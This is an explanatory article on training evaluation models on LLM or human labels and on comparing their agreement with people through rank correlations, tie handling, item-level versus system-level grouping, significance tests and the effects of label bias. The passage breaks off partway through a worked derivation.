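# Training evaluation models on LLM labels or human labels, and measuring their agreement with rank correlations

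## Learned evaluators and the labels they are trained on

An evaluation model, or evaluator, is a model trained to score the output of other models. It takes a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer and returns a number, or it picks the better of two candidates. Translation researchers call such models learned metrics. People who train chatbots call them reward models, because the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. A language model fine-tuned to write out verdicts is called a judge model. All of them learn from example outputs labeled for quality.

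For a long time people supplied the labels used to train evaluators, but now a large language model (LLM) prompted with a set of criteria often supplies them instead, faster and for much less money. To find out whether an evaluator trained on LLM labels agrees with people as well as one trained on human labels, researchers usually measure each evaluator's agreement with a rank correlation, either Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho. Both compare how two sets of scores order the same items, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

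### Why train an evaluator at all

The oldest automatic method counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. BLEU does this for translation and ROUGE for summaries. If the reference is "The doctor bought a car" and the output is "The physician purchased an automobile", the two share one word and the output scores close to zero. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, attributed the poor match between such scores and human judgement to this sensitivity to wording. The match is worst when the systems being compared are close in quality, which is when a developer most needs a metric.

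In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU still agreed with human judges at close to chance level on translations from Spanish into Esperanto, though it did moderately well in the other direction. Two learned metrics, MetricX and COMET, agreed with the judges significantly in both directions, even though neither had been fine-tuned on Esperanto. Matching rules make mistakes even on short answers with one correct value. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, graded 36 open models with pattern-matching rules and compared the grades with an LLM's verdicts. On multiple-choice questions, the rules ranked Qwen-3 32B about 18 places lower than the LLM's verdicts did, and the much smaller Gemma-3 4B six places higher, largely because of quirks of format and phrasing.

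People judge meaning better, but Sellam and colleagues describe crowdsourced evaluation as too slow and expensive for a daily development cycle. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites the same expense as a reason for the shift to AI-generated preference labels.

Asking a strong LLM to judge every output is fast but costs money. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 at low reasoning effort costs about $12 per 1,000 judgements, with a median response time of 1.89 seconds. That is a small expense for scoring one test set once, but every new checkpoint adds to it, and a training run that needs a million scores would spend $12,000 on judging alone. A small evaluator on the developer's own hardware has no fee per call and answers in milliseconds. In *PoQ-Judge*, a paper from the company DGrid AI, Tian, Ding and colleagues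 (2026) trained three such evaluators on GPT ratings, which took roughly 1, 13 and 15 milliseconds per item.

Small evaluators are fast and cheap, but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. Li and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. On RewardBench, a benchmark of mostly ordinary preferences, it chose the better answer 94.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6. On JudgeBench, where the right choice depends on knowledge, mathematics, code or reasoning, it scored 71.1%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6. A small evaluator can therefore replace a strong prompted judge on everyday preferences, but not yet on questions that require working out the answer.

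### From outputs to a trained evaluator

Training an evaluator starts with collecting outputs. Their inputs should resemble those the evaluator will later be used on, and their quality should vary, since a model trained only on good summaries cannot learn to recognize bad ones. For CSEM, a method that trains metrics on ChatGPT's ratings, Wang, Zhou and colleagues sampled candidates from several checkpoints of a generation model and added the human references (*Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation*, 2023). Collections also become outdated. Sellam and colleagues warn that an evaluator trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019.

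Next a labeller, either a person or an LLM, judges each output. The judgement may be a rating, such as one to five stars, a preference between two outputs for the same input, or a set of marked errors that a formula turns into a score. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, Yan recommends direct ratings for fairly objective properties, such as faithfulness to a source text, and pairwise preferences for subjective ones, such as tone. Ratings can also be converted into preferences. WMT, the annual translation evaluation campaign, has done this by treating the higher-rated of two translations as the winner and discarding pairs whose ratings differ by 25 points or less, so the evaluator is not trained on the closest pairs.

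The developer then fine-tunes a smaller pretrained model on the labelled outputs. This is often an encoder, a model that turns text into a vector but does not generate text. A small added layer maps the vector to a single number, and training adjusts the weights until the numbers fit the labels. The loss, which training minimizes, defines how closely they fit.

For ratings the usual loss is squared error:

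(s − y)²

Training minimises the squared error (s − y)², averaged over all examples, where s is the evaluator's score and y is the label. If the labeller gives a summary 4 stars and the evaluator gives it 2.5, the loss is 1.5² = 2.25. If training raises the score to 3.5, the loss falls to 0.25. The evaluator learns the labeller's scale as well as the labeller's ordering, so an evaluator trained on generous labels tends to give high scores.

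For preferences, the evaluator scores both outputs separately and the loss is logistic:

−log σ(s_A − s_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A is the output that the labeller preferred. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(s_A − s_B) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to the labeller's choice, assuming the Bradley–Terry model. If the evaluator scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to about 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.31. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give a loss of about 0.31, because the formula uses only the difference. The evaluator's scores therefore have no fixed zero, and the score of a single output means little on its own.

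Finally, the developer tests the evaluator by having it score outputs it has not seen and comparing the scores with test labels, which are human judgements held back from training. The developer can compare them at item level, on individual outputs, or at system level, after averaging each system's scores over many outputs.

Later learned evaluators followed the approach of two metrics from 2020, both trained on human labels. One of them, BLEURT, adds a single linear layer to the encoder BERT and minimises squared error on human ratings. With 5,360 training records for the 2017 WMT data, it reached an average Kendall's tau of 0.625 with human ratings of individual translations, compared with 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU. Before using the human ratings, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences to predict automatic signals, including BLEU and ROUGE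 scores. This earlier training raised the average tau of the larger version of the model from 0.598 to 0.625.

In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) gave the evaluator the source sentence as well as the reference, and trained three versions, each on a different kind of human judgement. The first predicts how much editing a person needed to repair the translation. The second predicts scores under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators mark errors by type and severity. Both are trained with squared error. The third learns which of two translations people rated higher, using a margin loss that places the better translation nearer to the source and the reference than the worse one. On English-to-German translations, the three versions reached taus of 0.383, 0.398 and 0.427 respectively, and BLEU reached 0.248.

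### Three questions that sound alike

"Are LLM labels as good as human labels?" can mean several different questions, and it is easy to confuse their answers.

One question is whether an LLM gives the same labels as people on the same outputs. This can be tested by comparing the two sets of labels, without training an evaluator. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had eleven people check a sample of an LLM's verdicts on whether answers were correct, and found 97.5% agreement across 3,212 annotations. However, the LLM was given the reference answer, which it would not have when judging an essay or a summary.

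How often an LLM's labels agree with human labels does not settle whether an evaluator trained on them will agree with people as well as one trained on human labels. An evaluator learns patterns shared across thousands of labels, so scattered mistakes tend to average out in training, but it can learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. Two LLMs that agree with people equally often could therefore produce evaluators of quite different quality. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their encoder on about a million LLM labels and scored it mainly against further labels from the same LLM. They did not train the same encoder on human labels for comparison. Given how close the LLM labels are to human ones, that encoder would probably have performed about as well, but the experiment did not measure this.

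Agreement can also be measured by whether the two kinds of label, or the two evaluators, rank whole systems in the same order, as on a leaderboard. Averages over many outputs can hide large disagreements about individual ones. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites work by Mehri and Eskenazi on conversational systems in which the system-level Spearman correlation was 1, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the metric. The better evaluator can also differ between the two levels. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports strong results for large LLMs at system level, but baseline metrics with access to a reference beat them on individual segments.

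### What the labels are for

How good the labels need to be depends on what they are used for. Suppose people give three systems average scores of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, and an LLM gives the same systems 4.6, 4.3 and 4.2. The LLM's labels are good enough for picking the best system, because they put the systems in the same order as the human labels and so have a rank correlation of 1 with them. But a team that used them to report how good the best system is would overstate its score by 0.6 points and understate its lead over the worst system as 0.4 instead of 1.0.

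Collecting more LLM labels would not remove any bias in them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) defines the target of a comparison as the true difference in human scores between two systems, E[Y₁ − Y₂], where Y₁ and Y₂ are the human scores of the two systems' outputs. Averaging automatic scores over M inputs gives an estimate whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but any bias stays the same, so a large sample can give a very precise estimate that is still wrong. A small sample of human scores gives an estimate that is right on average but too noisy to separate similar systems.

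Training an evaluator on the compressed scale in the example might do no harm, since an evaluator that copied the scale would still order outputs correctly. Training is more likely to suffer if the LLM overrates a particular kind of text than if it overrates all outputs evenly, and three system averages cannot show which it does. LLM labels that rank systems perfectly may therefore still be poor training data, or they may be good training data even though their scores should not be quoted as measures of absolute quality.

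### A fair comparison of labellers

To find out how the choice of labeller affects an evaluator, an experimenter has to change only the labeller. People and an LLM label the same outputs, using the same scale and instructions as far as possible. The experimenter then fine-tunes two copies of one pretrained model, one on each set of labels, with the same loss and settings, and compares both copies' scores with human judgements of outputs that neither has seen. Repeating the training with different random starting points shows how much of any gap between the copies is due to chance.

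Without these controls, comparisons like the one between COMET's three versions are hard to interpret. The editing-effort version was trained on 173,000 examples from information technology and the life sciences, and the MQM version on 12,000 customer-support messages. The preference version was trained on WMT's human judgements from 2017 and 2018 and tested on those from 2019. With English as the source, it beat the other two in seven of eight language pairs. Some of that lead may come from the kind of label, some from familiar text and some from the training objective, but the results can't separate these effects. Rei and colleagues didn't need to separate them to build a metric, but someone choosing a labeller would.

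Comparisons of LLM and human labels also need to account for the number of labels, because LLM labels are cheap and the sets tend to be large. Training on equal numbers of each shows which labels improve the evaluator more per example. Developers often want to know which labels produce the better evaluator for the same budget, and LLM labels can do so even when they are less useful per example.

The test labels must come from people, preferably people who did not label the training set. If the LLM also labels the test set, the evaluator trained on its labels scores higher for reproducing the LLM's labeling patterns. If the same few annotators label both sets, the human-trained evaluator gets a similar advantage. Replacing human test labels with an automatic score makes a low correlation hard to interpret. Tian and colleagues compared their GPT-trained evaluators with a score based on word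 overlap with a reference answer. The correlation was 0.830 on question answering but only 0.199 on summaries. They attribute the drop mainly to the overlap score and may well be right, but only human ratings of those summaries could rule out a weak evaluator.

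## How Kendall and Spearman correlations measure agreement

After two copies of an evaluator score the same test outputs, the experimenter has three sets of scores, one from humans and one from each copy. The rank correlation between a copy's scores and the human scores depends on the evaluator, but also on which coefficient is used, how it handles ties, and whether the experimenter compares individual outputs or system averages.

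### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is a count of pairs. A pair of outputs is concordant if the evaluator and the human judges put the same output higher, and discordant if they put the two in opposite orders. For n outputs with C concordant pairs and D discordant pairs, the simplest version is

tau-a = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Suppose people have rated five summaries from 1 to 5, and an evaluator has scored the same summaries between 0 and 1:

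| Summary | Human score | Evaluator score | Human rank | Evaluator rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |

Five summaries make ten pairs, eight of which are concordant. D and E are discordant, because people rated D higher and the evaluator rated E higher. B and C have the same human score, so that pair is tied and counts as neither. Tau-a is therefore (8 − 1)/10 = 0.70.

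Ties keep tau-a below 1 even when nothing is in the wrong order. Comparing the human column with itself would give only 0.90, because one of the ten pairs is a tie. Tau-b, which Kendall published in 1945, corrects for this:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_e))

T_h is the number of pairs that tie only in the human scores, and T_e is the number that tie only in the evaluator's scores. Here T_h is 1 and T_e is 0, so tau-b is 7/√(10 × 9) = 0.74. Comparing the human column with itself now gives 1.

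If there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, and tau is a rescaled version of pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the output that people prefer. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, derive tau = 2 × accuracy − 1, which rearranges to

pairwise accuracy = (tau + 1)/2

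If we ignore ties, BLEURT's tau of 0.625 on the 2017 translation data means that it ordered about 81% of pairs correctly. BLEU, with a tau of 0.324, ordered about 66% correctly. An evaluator that scored at random would order about half the pairs correctly and have a tau near 0.

### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho compares positions in the two rankings. Each score gives way to its rank, with tied outputs sharing the average of the places they occupy, which is why B and C both have a human rank of 2.5. Rho is then the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks:

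rho = Σ(p_i − p̄)(q_i − q̄) / √(Σ(p_i − p̄)² × Σ(q_i − q̄)²)

Here p_i and q_i are the human and evaluator ranks of output i, and p̄ and q̄ are their averages. For the five summaries, the formula gives 8.5/√(9.5 × 10) = 0.872. Textbooks often print a shortcut, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an output's two ranks. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties, so it gives a slightly different value here, 0.875.

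Tau, rho and Pearson's r are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, present all three as cases of one general coefficient, which they credit to Daniels:

Σ a_ij b_ij / √(Σ a_ij² × Σ b_ij²)

The sums run over all pairs of outputs i and j, where a_ij is the difference between the two outputs in the human scores and b_ij is the difference in the evaluator's scores. Pearson's r uses these raw score differences. Rho uses differences in rank, which count the places between the two outputs. Tau uses only the sign of each difference (plus, minus or zero), which shows which output is higher.

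### Why tau is usually smaller than rho

If two rankings of five outputs have no ties and differ only by a swap of two neighbours, one of the ten pairs is discordant and tau is 0.8 instead of 1. Rho is 0.9, because each of the two outputs has moved only one place. If the best and worst outputs are swapped instead, tau falls to −0.4 and rho to −0.6. Small displacements reduce rho less than tau, but large ones can reduce it more. Reasonably good evaluators mostly confuse outputs of similar quality, so their rho is usually higher than their tau.

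The size of the gap is predictable when the human and evaluator scores follow a joint normal distribution. If their Pearson correlation is r, the expected values in a large sample, as Xu and colleagues list them, are

tau = (2/π) arcsin r

rho = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

When r is 0.5, tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.48. When r is 0.8, tau is 0.59 and rho is 0.79. For weak correlations, rho is about one and a half times tau. An evaluator with a reported rho of 0.48 is therefore not necessarily better than one with a reported tau of 0.33.

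Converting one coefficient into the other is unreliable without the normal assumption. *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig, 2015) shows which combinations of the two are possible for continuous scores. At a tau of 0.6, rho can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.92.

The two coefficients can also disagree about which evaluator is better. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used prompted LLMs to rank 18 models and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. In one set-up, GPT-4o had the higher rho (0.944 against 0.938 for GPT-4-turbo), but GPT-4-turbo had the higher tau (0.843 against 0.804). GPT-4-turbo put 141 of the 153 pairs of models in the same order as Chatbot Arena and GPT-4o put 138, but GPT-4o's mistakes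 moved models fewer places. These differences are too small to be a good reason to choose one evaluator over the other.

### Ties in real test sets

Suppose a second evaluator gives the five summaries whole stars: 5, 4, 4, 2 and 2. It has the same eight concordant pairs as the first evaluator and no discordant ones. B and C tie in both columns, while D and E tie only in the evaluator's. Tau-b is 8/√(8 × 9) = 0.94 and rho is 0.97, compared with 0.74 and 0.87 for the first evaluator. Part of this gain is deserved because the second evaluator doesn't reverse D and E, but it doesn't order them correctly either. Breaking that tie with a coin toss would give a tau-b of 1.00 or 0.78, which averages 0.89, so the coarse scale itself adds about 0.05.

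Ties are common in current data. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined the 2022 WMT data, in which expert translators had marked errors under MQM. Of all pairs of German translations of the same English sentence, 53% had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Among automatic evaluators, GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 for a quality score, gave equal scores to 70% of these pairs, while Metric-X, whose scores are continuous, did so for 0.7%.

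Tau-b handles this mixture poorly. In an example from the same paper, the human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. An evaluator that gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 gets every tie right and puts one pair in the wrong order. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it scores six pairs differently that people scored the same. Their tau-b values are almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.77. WMT has also used several of its own versions of Kendall's tau over the years. One of them counts a tie in the evaluator's scores as a mistake whenever people saw a difference. On the English-to-German data, GEMBA with GPT-4 ranks first of 18 metrics under tau-b and 15th under that version.

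Tau-b has another weakness when researchers calculate it separately for each source text and average the results. If an evaluator gives every translation of a text the same score, tau-b is undefined for that text because the formula divides by zero, and in practice the text is left out of the average. An evaluator could therefore raise its average by giving equal scores whenever a text's translations are hard to rank. Deutsch and colleagues got large increases in Metric-X's average tau-b just by rounding its scores into a few buckets.

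They propose a version of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties:

accuracy with ties = (C + T_he) / (all pairs)

T_he is the number of pairs that tie in both columns. In the five-summary example, the continuous evaluator gets 8/10 and the star evaluator gets 9/10. The proposal adds tie calibration so that continuous evaluators are not at a disadvantage. This method counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and searches for the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. If the continuous evaluator had scored B and C at 0.74 and 0.76, a threshold of 0.05 would turn them into a tie and raise its accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9. On the English-to-German data, Metric-X ranks first by this measure and GEMBA with GPT-4 ranks sixth.

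The threshold is chosen on the same test set used to rank the evaluators, which slightly inflates all their agreement scores. It also does not always work as well on new data. A threshold for BLEURT chosen on the 2021 English-to-German data worked about as well in 2022, but one for Chinese-to-English did not, probably because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

How finely an evaluator grades can also change its correlation with human ratings. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-Turbo to rate each output up to ten times and averaged the ratings to get a finer scale. As the number of ratings grew, its item-level agreement with people rose under Pearson's r and Spearman's rho but stayed nearly flat under Kendall's tau. In a comparison of labellers, this matters most when one of the evaluators is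 the labelling LLM itself, which gives whole-star ratings. Two trained copies of one model both produce continuous scores, so ties affect them about equally.

### Item level and system level

A test set usually contains outputs from several systems for the same source texts, so the correlation between human and evaluator scores can be computed in more than one way. In the example table below, systems X, Y and Z have each summarised four articles. Each cell gives the human score followed by the evaluator's score.

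| | X | Y | Z | Tau within the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 0.33 |
| Article 2 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 1 | 0.33 |
| Article 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | −0.33 |
| Article 4 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 0.33 |
| Average | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 2.25 | |

The evaluator orders only 7 of the 12 within-article pairs correctly, and its average tau over the four articles is 0.17. Pooling all twelve summaries gives a tau-b of 0.34. Computing tau-b across the four articles for each system, then averaging over the systems, gives 0.21. But the evaluator's system averages are in the same order as the human averages, so tau and rho are both 1 at the system level. Its errors on system Y, for example, are −2, +2, +2 and −2, which cancel in the average.

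All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The within-article figure matters for picking the best of several summaries of one article, which the evaluator would do poorly. The system-level figure matters for choosing which system to release. It is also the easiest to get by luck, because three systems have only six possible orders and an evaluator that guessed would match the human order one time in six.

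A pooled correlation partly reflects differences in difficulty between texts. An evaluator that scored all summaries of an easy article high and all summaries of a hard one low could have a respectable pooled correlation even if it could not distinguish between summaries of the same article. WMT has usually grouped translations by source text, but it pooled them in 2021 and reported all three item-level groupings in 2022. Readers therefore need to check the grouping before comparing published correlations, but Gao, Hu and colleagues complain that some papers do not state it.

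An evaluator chosen for judging individual answers may be a poor choice for ranking systems, and vice versa. Gao, Liu and colleagues ranked the same LLM judges twice against the same human preferences, once by accuracy on individual pairs of answers and once by how well each judge's aggregated system ranking correlated with the human one. The two rankings of judges differed substantially. System-level results also depend on the prompts. With Qwen-2.5-72B as the judge, rho with Chatbot Arena was 0.49 on one set of prompts and 0.84 on another.

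### Systems of similar quality

A test set with a few very good and a few very bad systems produces a high correlation, because most of its pairs are easy. Developers more often need to compare two similar checkpoints. Gao, Liu and colleagues measured how judges handle similar systems by calculating tau only over pairs whose Arena ratings differed by no more than a chosen amount. They left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so that the remaining human preferences were clear. For nearly every judge, tau dropped sharply as the allowed difference shrank. With GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval prompts, it fell by 0.25 for systems about 40 rating points apart.

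Pairwise accuracy has another problem with similar systems, which is that it treats a narrow preference like a decisive one. Thompson and colleagues propose soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how certain the human and evaluator preferences are:

SPA = average over all pairs of systems of 1 − |p_h − p_e|

Both p-values come from a permutation test. The test repeatedly swaps two systems' scores on randomly chosen texts and records how often the resulting difference in averages is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the system listed first is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means the scores give no evidence that either is better.

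Suppose human scores clearly favor the first system, with p_h at 0.02, and the evaluator's scores favor it only slightly, with p_e at 0.40. Ordinary pairwise accuracy for this pair is 1, and SPA is 0.62. If both sets of scores show almost no difference between the systems, with p-values of 0.48 and 0.52, ordinary accuracy is 0 because the p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.5, and SPA is 0.96.

SPA makes it easier to tell evaluators apart. The 2022 English-to-German data had 14 systems, which form 91 pairs, so ordinary pairwise accuracy could only change in steps of 1/91, and the 21 metrics shared 11 different values. SPA gave each metric its own value and raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163, out of 210 comparisons. WMT made SPA its official system-level measure in 2024, after using Spearman's rho until 2013, Pearson's r until 2020 and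 pairwise accuracy from 2021. SPA depends on the size of the test set, because adding texts moves the p-values towards 0 and 1, which brings SPA closer to ordinary pairwise accuracy.

### What rank correlation leaves out

If the star evaluator becomes one star stricter, its scores of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 2 become 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1. It then matches the human score on one summary out of five instead of four. Tau-b is still 0.94 and rho is still 0.97, because subtracting the same amount from every score does not change their order.

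Coefficients of agreement do register the offset. Cohen's kappa is the share of identical labels, corrected for chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the observed share of identical labels and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The extra strictness lowers kappa from 0.72 to 0.05. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can weight each disagreement by its size. With squared differences as the weight, it falls only from 0.95 to 0.82, because every label is still within one star of the human one. Kappa and alpha are useful for checking whether an LLM gives the same labels as people. They are less useful for a trained evaluator whose scores run from 0 to 1 or, like a reward model's, have no fixed zero.

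In search evaluation, rank correlation can be high even when agreement on labels is low. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite results for UMBRELA, a tool that prompts an LLM to grade how relevant a document is to a query. UMBRELA gave its top grade to 3,063 documents, while human assessors gave it to 2,429. Its kappa with the assessors on the four-point scale was only 0.3 to 0.4, but the system rankings based on its labels and on human labels had a tau of 0.87 to 0.94, close to the 0.9 that search researchers often treat as a minimum. UMBRELA's leniency explains only part of this contrast. Tau is computed from system averages, where errors on single documents partly cancel.

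Distorting the scale does not change tau or rho either. Raising each of the first evaluator's scores to the tenth power pushes most of them towards zero, which lowers Pearson's r with the human scores from 0.93 to 0.76. However, a single extreme point can dominate Pearson's r. Deutsch and colleagues added one distant point to a noisy set of scores and got an r of 0.99, compared with a tau of 0.82. They recommend reporting both Pearson's r and Kendall's tau when scale and order both matter.

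Errors among the best outputs barely show either. Imagine an evaluator that orders 100 outputs perfectly except that it reverses the top ten. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs are discordant, so tau is 0.98, and rho is 0.998. Yet a developer who used the evaluator to select the best output would get the tenth best every time. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, designed a coefficient for this situation, now known as tau-AP:

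tau-AP = 2/(n − 1) × Σ c_i/(i − 1) − 1

The sum runs over positions 2 to n in the evaluator's ranking, and c_i is the number of outputs above position i that people also rank above the output at that position. Dividing by i − 1, the number of outputs above position i, gives more weight to mistakes near the top, where that number is small. Reversing the top ten gives a tau-AP of 0.82, and reversing the bottom ten gives 0.99. This formula doesn't handle ties, but later versions do. *When rank order isn't enough* proposes two correlations for search systems that account for whether score differences are statistically significant. One of them also gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

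### Confidence intervals and tests

A correlation from a small sample is very uncertain. When two columns of n scores are unrelated, the standard deviation of tau, from the variance formula in Xu and colleagues, is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For five outputs the standard deviation is 0.41, so the 0.70 in the first example is weak evidence of agreement. SummEval, a widely used test set of summaries with human ratings, has 16 systems and 100 articles. By this formula, a tau over its 16 system averages has a standard deviation of 0.19. A tau over all 1,600 summaries would have a standard deviation of 0.017 if the summaries were independent. They are not, because summaries of the same article are all affected by how difficult it is to summarize.

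The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without assuming that scores within an article are independent. The experimenter draws 100 articles at random, with replacement, from the 100 in the test set, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each article keeps all of its summaries and scores. The experimenter recalculates the correlation, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This interval shows how much the correlation might vary with other articles and the same systems. To cover other systems, the experimenter also draws the systems with replacement, which usually widens the interval because few test sets have more than about 16 systems.

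The number of texts matters more than the number of comparisons on each. Gao, Liu and colleagues fixed the total number of comparisons an LLM judge could make and used the bootstrap to vary how many prompts those comparisons covered. Using fewer prompts with more comparisons on each lowered both the average correlation with Chatbot Arena and the lower bound of its confidence interval.

Two separate intervals are a poor way to compare an LLM-trained evaluator with a human-trained one. Both copies have scored the same outputs and face the same human scores, so a difficult set of articles lowers both correlations together. The intervals can overlap widely even when one copy is reliably better. A paired permutation test uses this shared structure, and Gao, Hu and colleagues set out the steps:

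1. Calculate each copy's correlation with the human scores and take the difference.
2. For each output, toss a coin, and on heads exchange the two copies' scores.
3. Recalculate both correlations and their difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference, ignoring its sign, is larger than the original one.

If the copies were equally good, exchanging their scores would make no systematic difference. Suppose the human-trained copy has a tau of 0.45 and the LLM-trained copy 0.42. If only 12 of 1,000 random exchanges produce a gap larger than 0.03, the p-value is 0.012, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The scores need to be on a common scale before the exchange, because mixing scores from a copy trained on five stars with scores from one trained on a 100-point scale would distort both correlations and invalidate the test.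 Thompson and colleagues use a variant that exchanges all the scores for a text at once, which keeps related outputs together.

The test compares two particular trained models, so it does not replace repeated training runs. Its power also depends heavily on which correlation measure is used. Gao, Hu and colleagues ran it on every pair among 32 metrics, using 30 sets of human ratings for summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and text generated from data. The average p-value was 0.38 for Kendall's tau over system averages, 0.125 for tau over pooled outputs, and 0.107, the lowest, for Pearson's r over pooled outputs. They also split each data set in half at random and measured how well the two halves agreed in ranking the metrics. The agreement was 0.49 for tau over system averages and 0.77 for Pearson's r over pooled outputs.

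These results favour pooled Pearson's r for sensitivity and stability, but a measure can be stable because it consistently rewards the wrong skill, such as recognising easy texts. Within-text tau is a reasonable compromise for comparing labellers, because it removes the effect of text difficulty and lost little sensitivity or stability in these tests, with an average p-value of 0.149 and an agreement between halves of 0.74. System-level correlations over a dozen systems will often show no significant difference between an LLM-trained and a human-trained evaluator, even when one exists.

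## What errors in the labels do to an evaluator

If the permutation test finds that an evaluator trained on LLM labels agrees less with people than a copy trained on human labels, one reason may be that the LLM labels contain more mistakes. But the number of mistakes matters less than whether they follow a pattern.

Random error in the labels is unrelated to the features of the text, and it mostly averages out in training. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces it to ambiguous texts, inconsistent human judgement and the randomness in an LLM's sampling. Systematic error depends on a feature of the text, such as its length, and the evaluator learns to reproduce the error.

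### Random mistakes and patterned ones

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on a mix of correctly and randomly labelled images, then tested them on clean data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 90% with 100 random labels for every correct one. But networks needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90%, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

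The networks also performed well when the wrong labels favoured particular digits, as long as the correct digit remained the most common label. But in all these experiments, the wrong label depended at most on which digit the image showed. A preference for long answers depends on the individual text, so these results give little evidence about its effect.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compares the two kinds of error at equal accuracy. The experimenters trained simple classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's internal representations of science questions. One classifier, which used only some of the features, labelled the data for a student with access to all of them. The student could reproduce the labeller's mistakes and ended up little better than the labeller. The experimenters then flipped some of the true labels at random to match the labeller's error rate, and a student trained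 on these was substantially more accurate than its labels. In a further test, they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, again without changing the error rate, and the students learned those errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model.

A labeller that makes fewer mistakes can distort results more. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates three annotators who record adverse events in a drug trial where the true effect is 1.0. The least accurate annotator made random errors, which reduced the estimated effect to 0.62. One of the more accurate annotators undercounted adverse events among treated patients, which reduced the estimate to 0.37. The other undercounted them in the control group, which raised the estimate to 1.43. The simulation did not train an evaluator, but it is a good reason not to choose a labeller by accuracy alone.

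### When cheap labels are enough

A constructed example makes the trade-off between cheap biased labels and expensive unbiased ones exact. Its numbers are invented. Let q be the true quality of a text and v an irrelevant feature, such as length. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are unrelated to each other. The LLM's labels follow

LLM label = q + b·v + noise

where b is the strength of the bias. With unlimited labels the noise averages out and the evaluator's score becomes q + b·v. The covariance of that score with q is 1 and its variance is 1 + b², so

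correlation with true quality = 1/√(1 + b²)

If b is 0.5, the correlation is 0.89, and adding more LLM labels will not raise it. If q and v are normally distributed, Spearman's rho is also 0.89 and Kendall's tau is 0.70.

Now suppose people's labels are noisy but unbiased. An evaluator trained on n of them learns q plus an estimation error, which shrinks as n grows. If the variance of that error is c/n,

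correlation with true quality = 1/√(1 + c/n)

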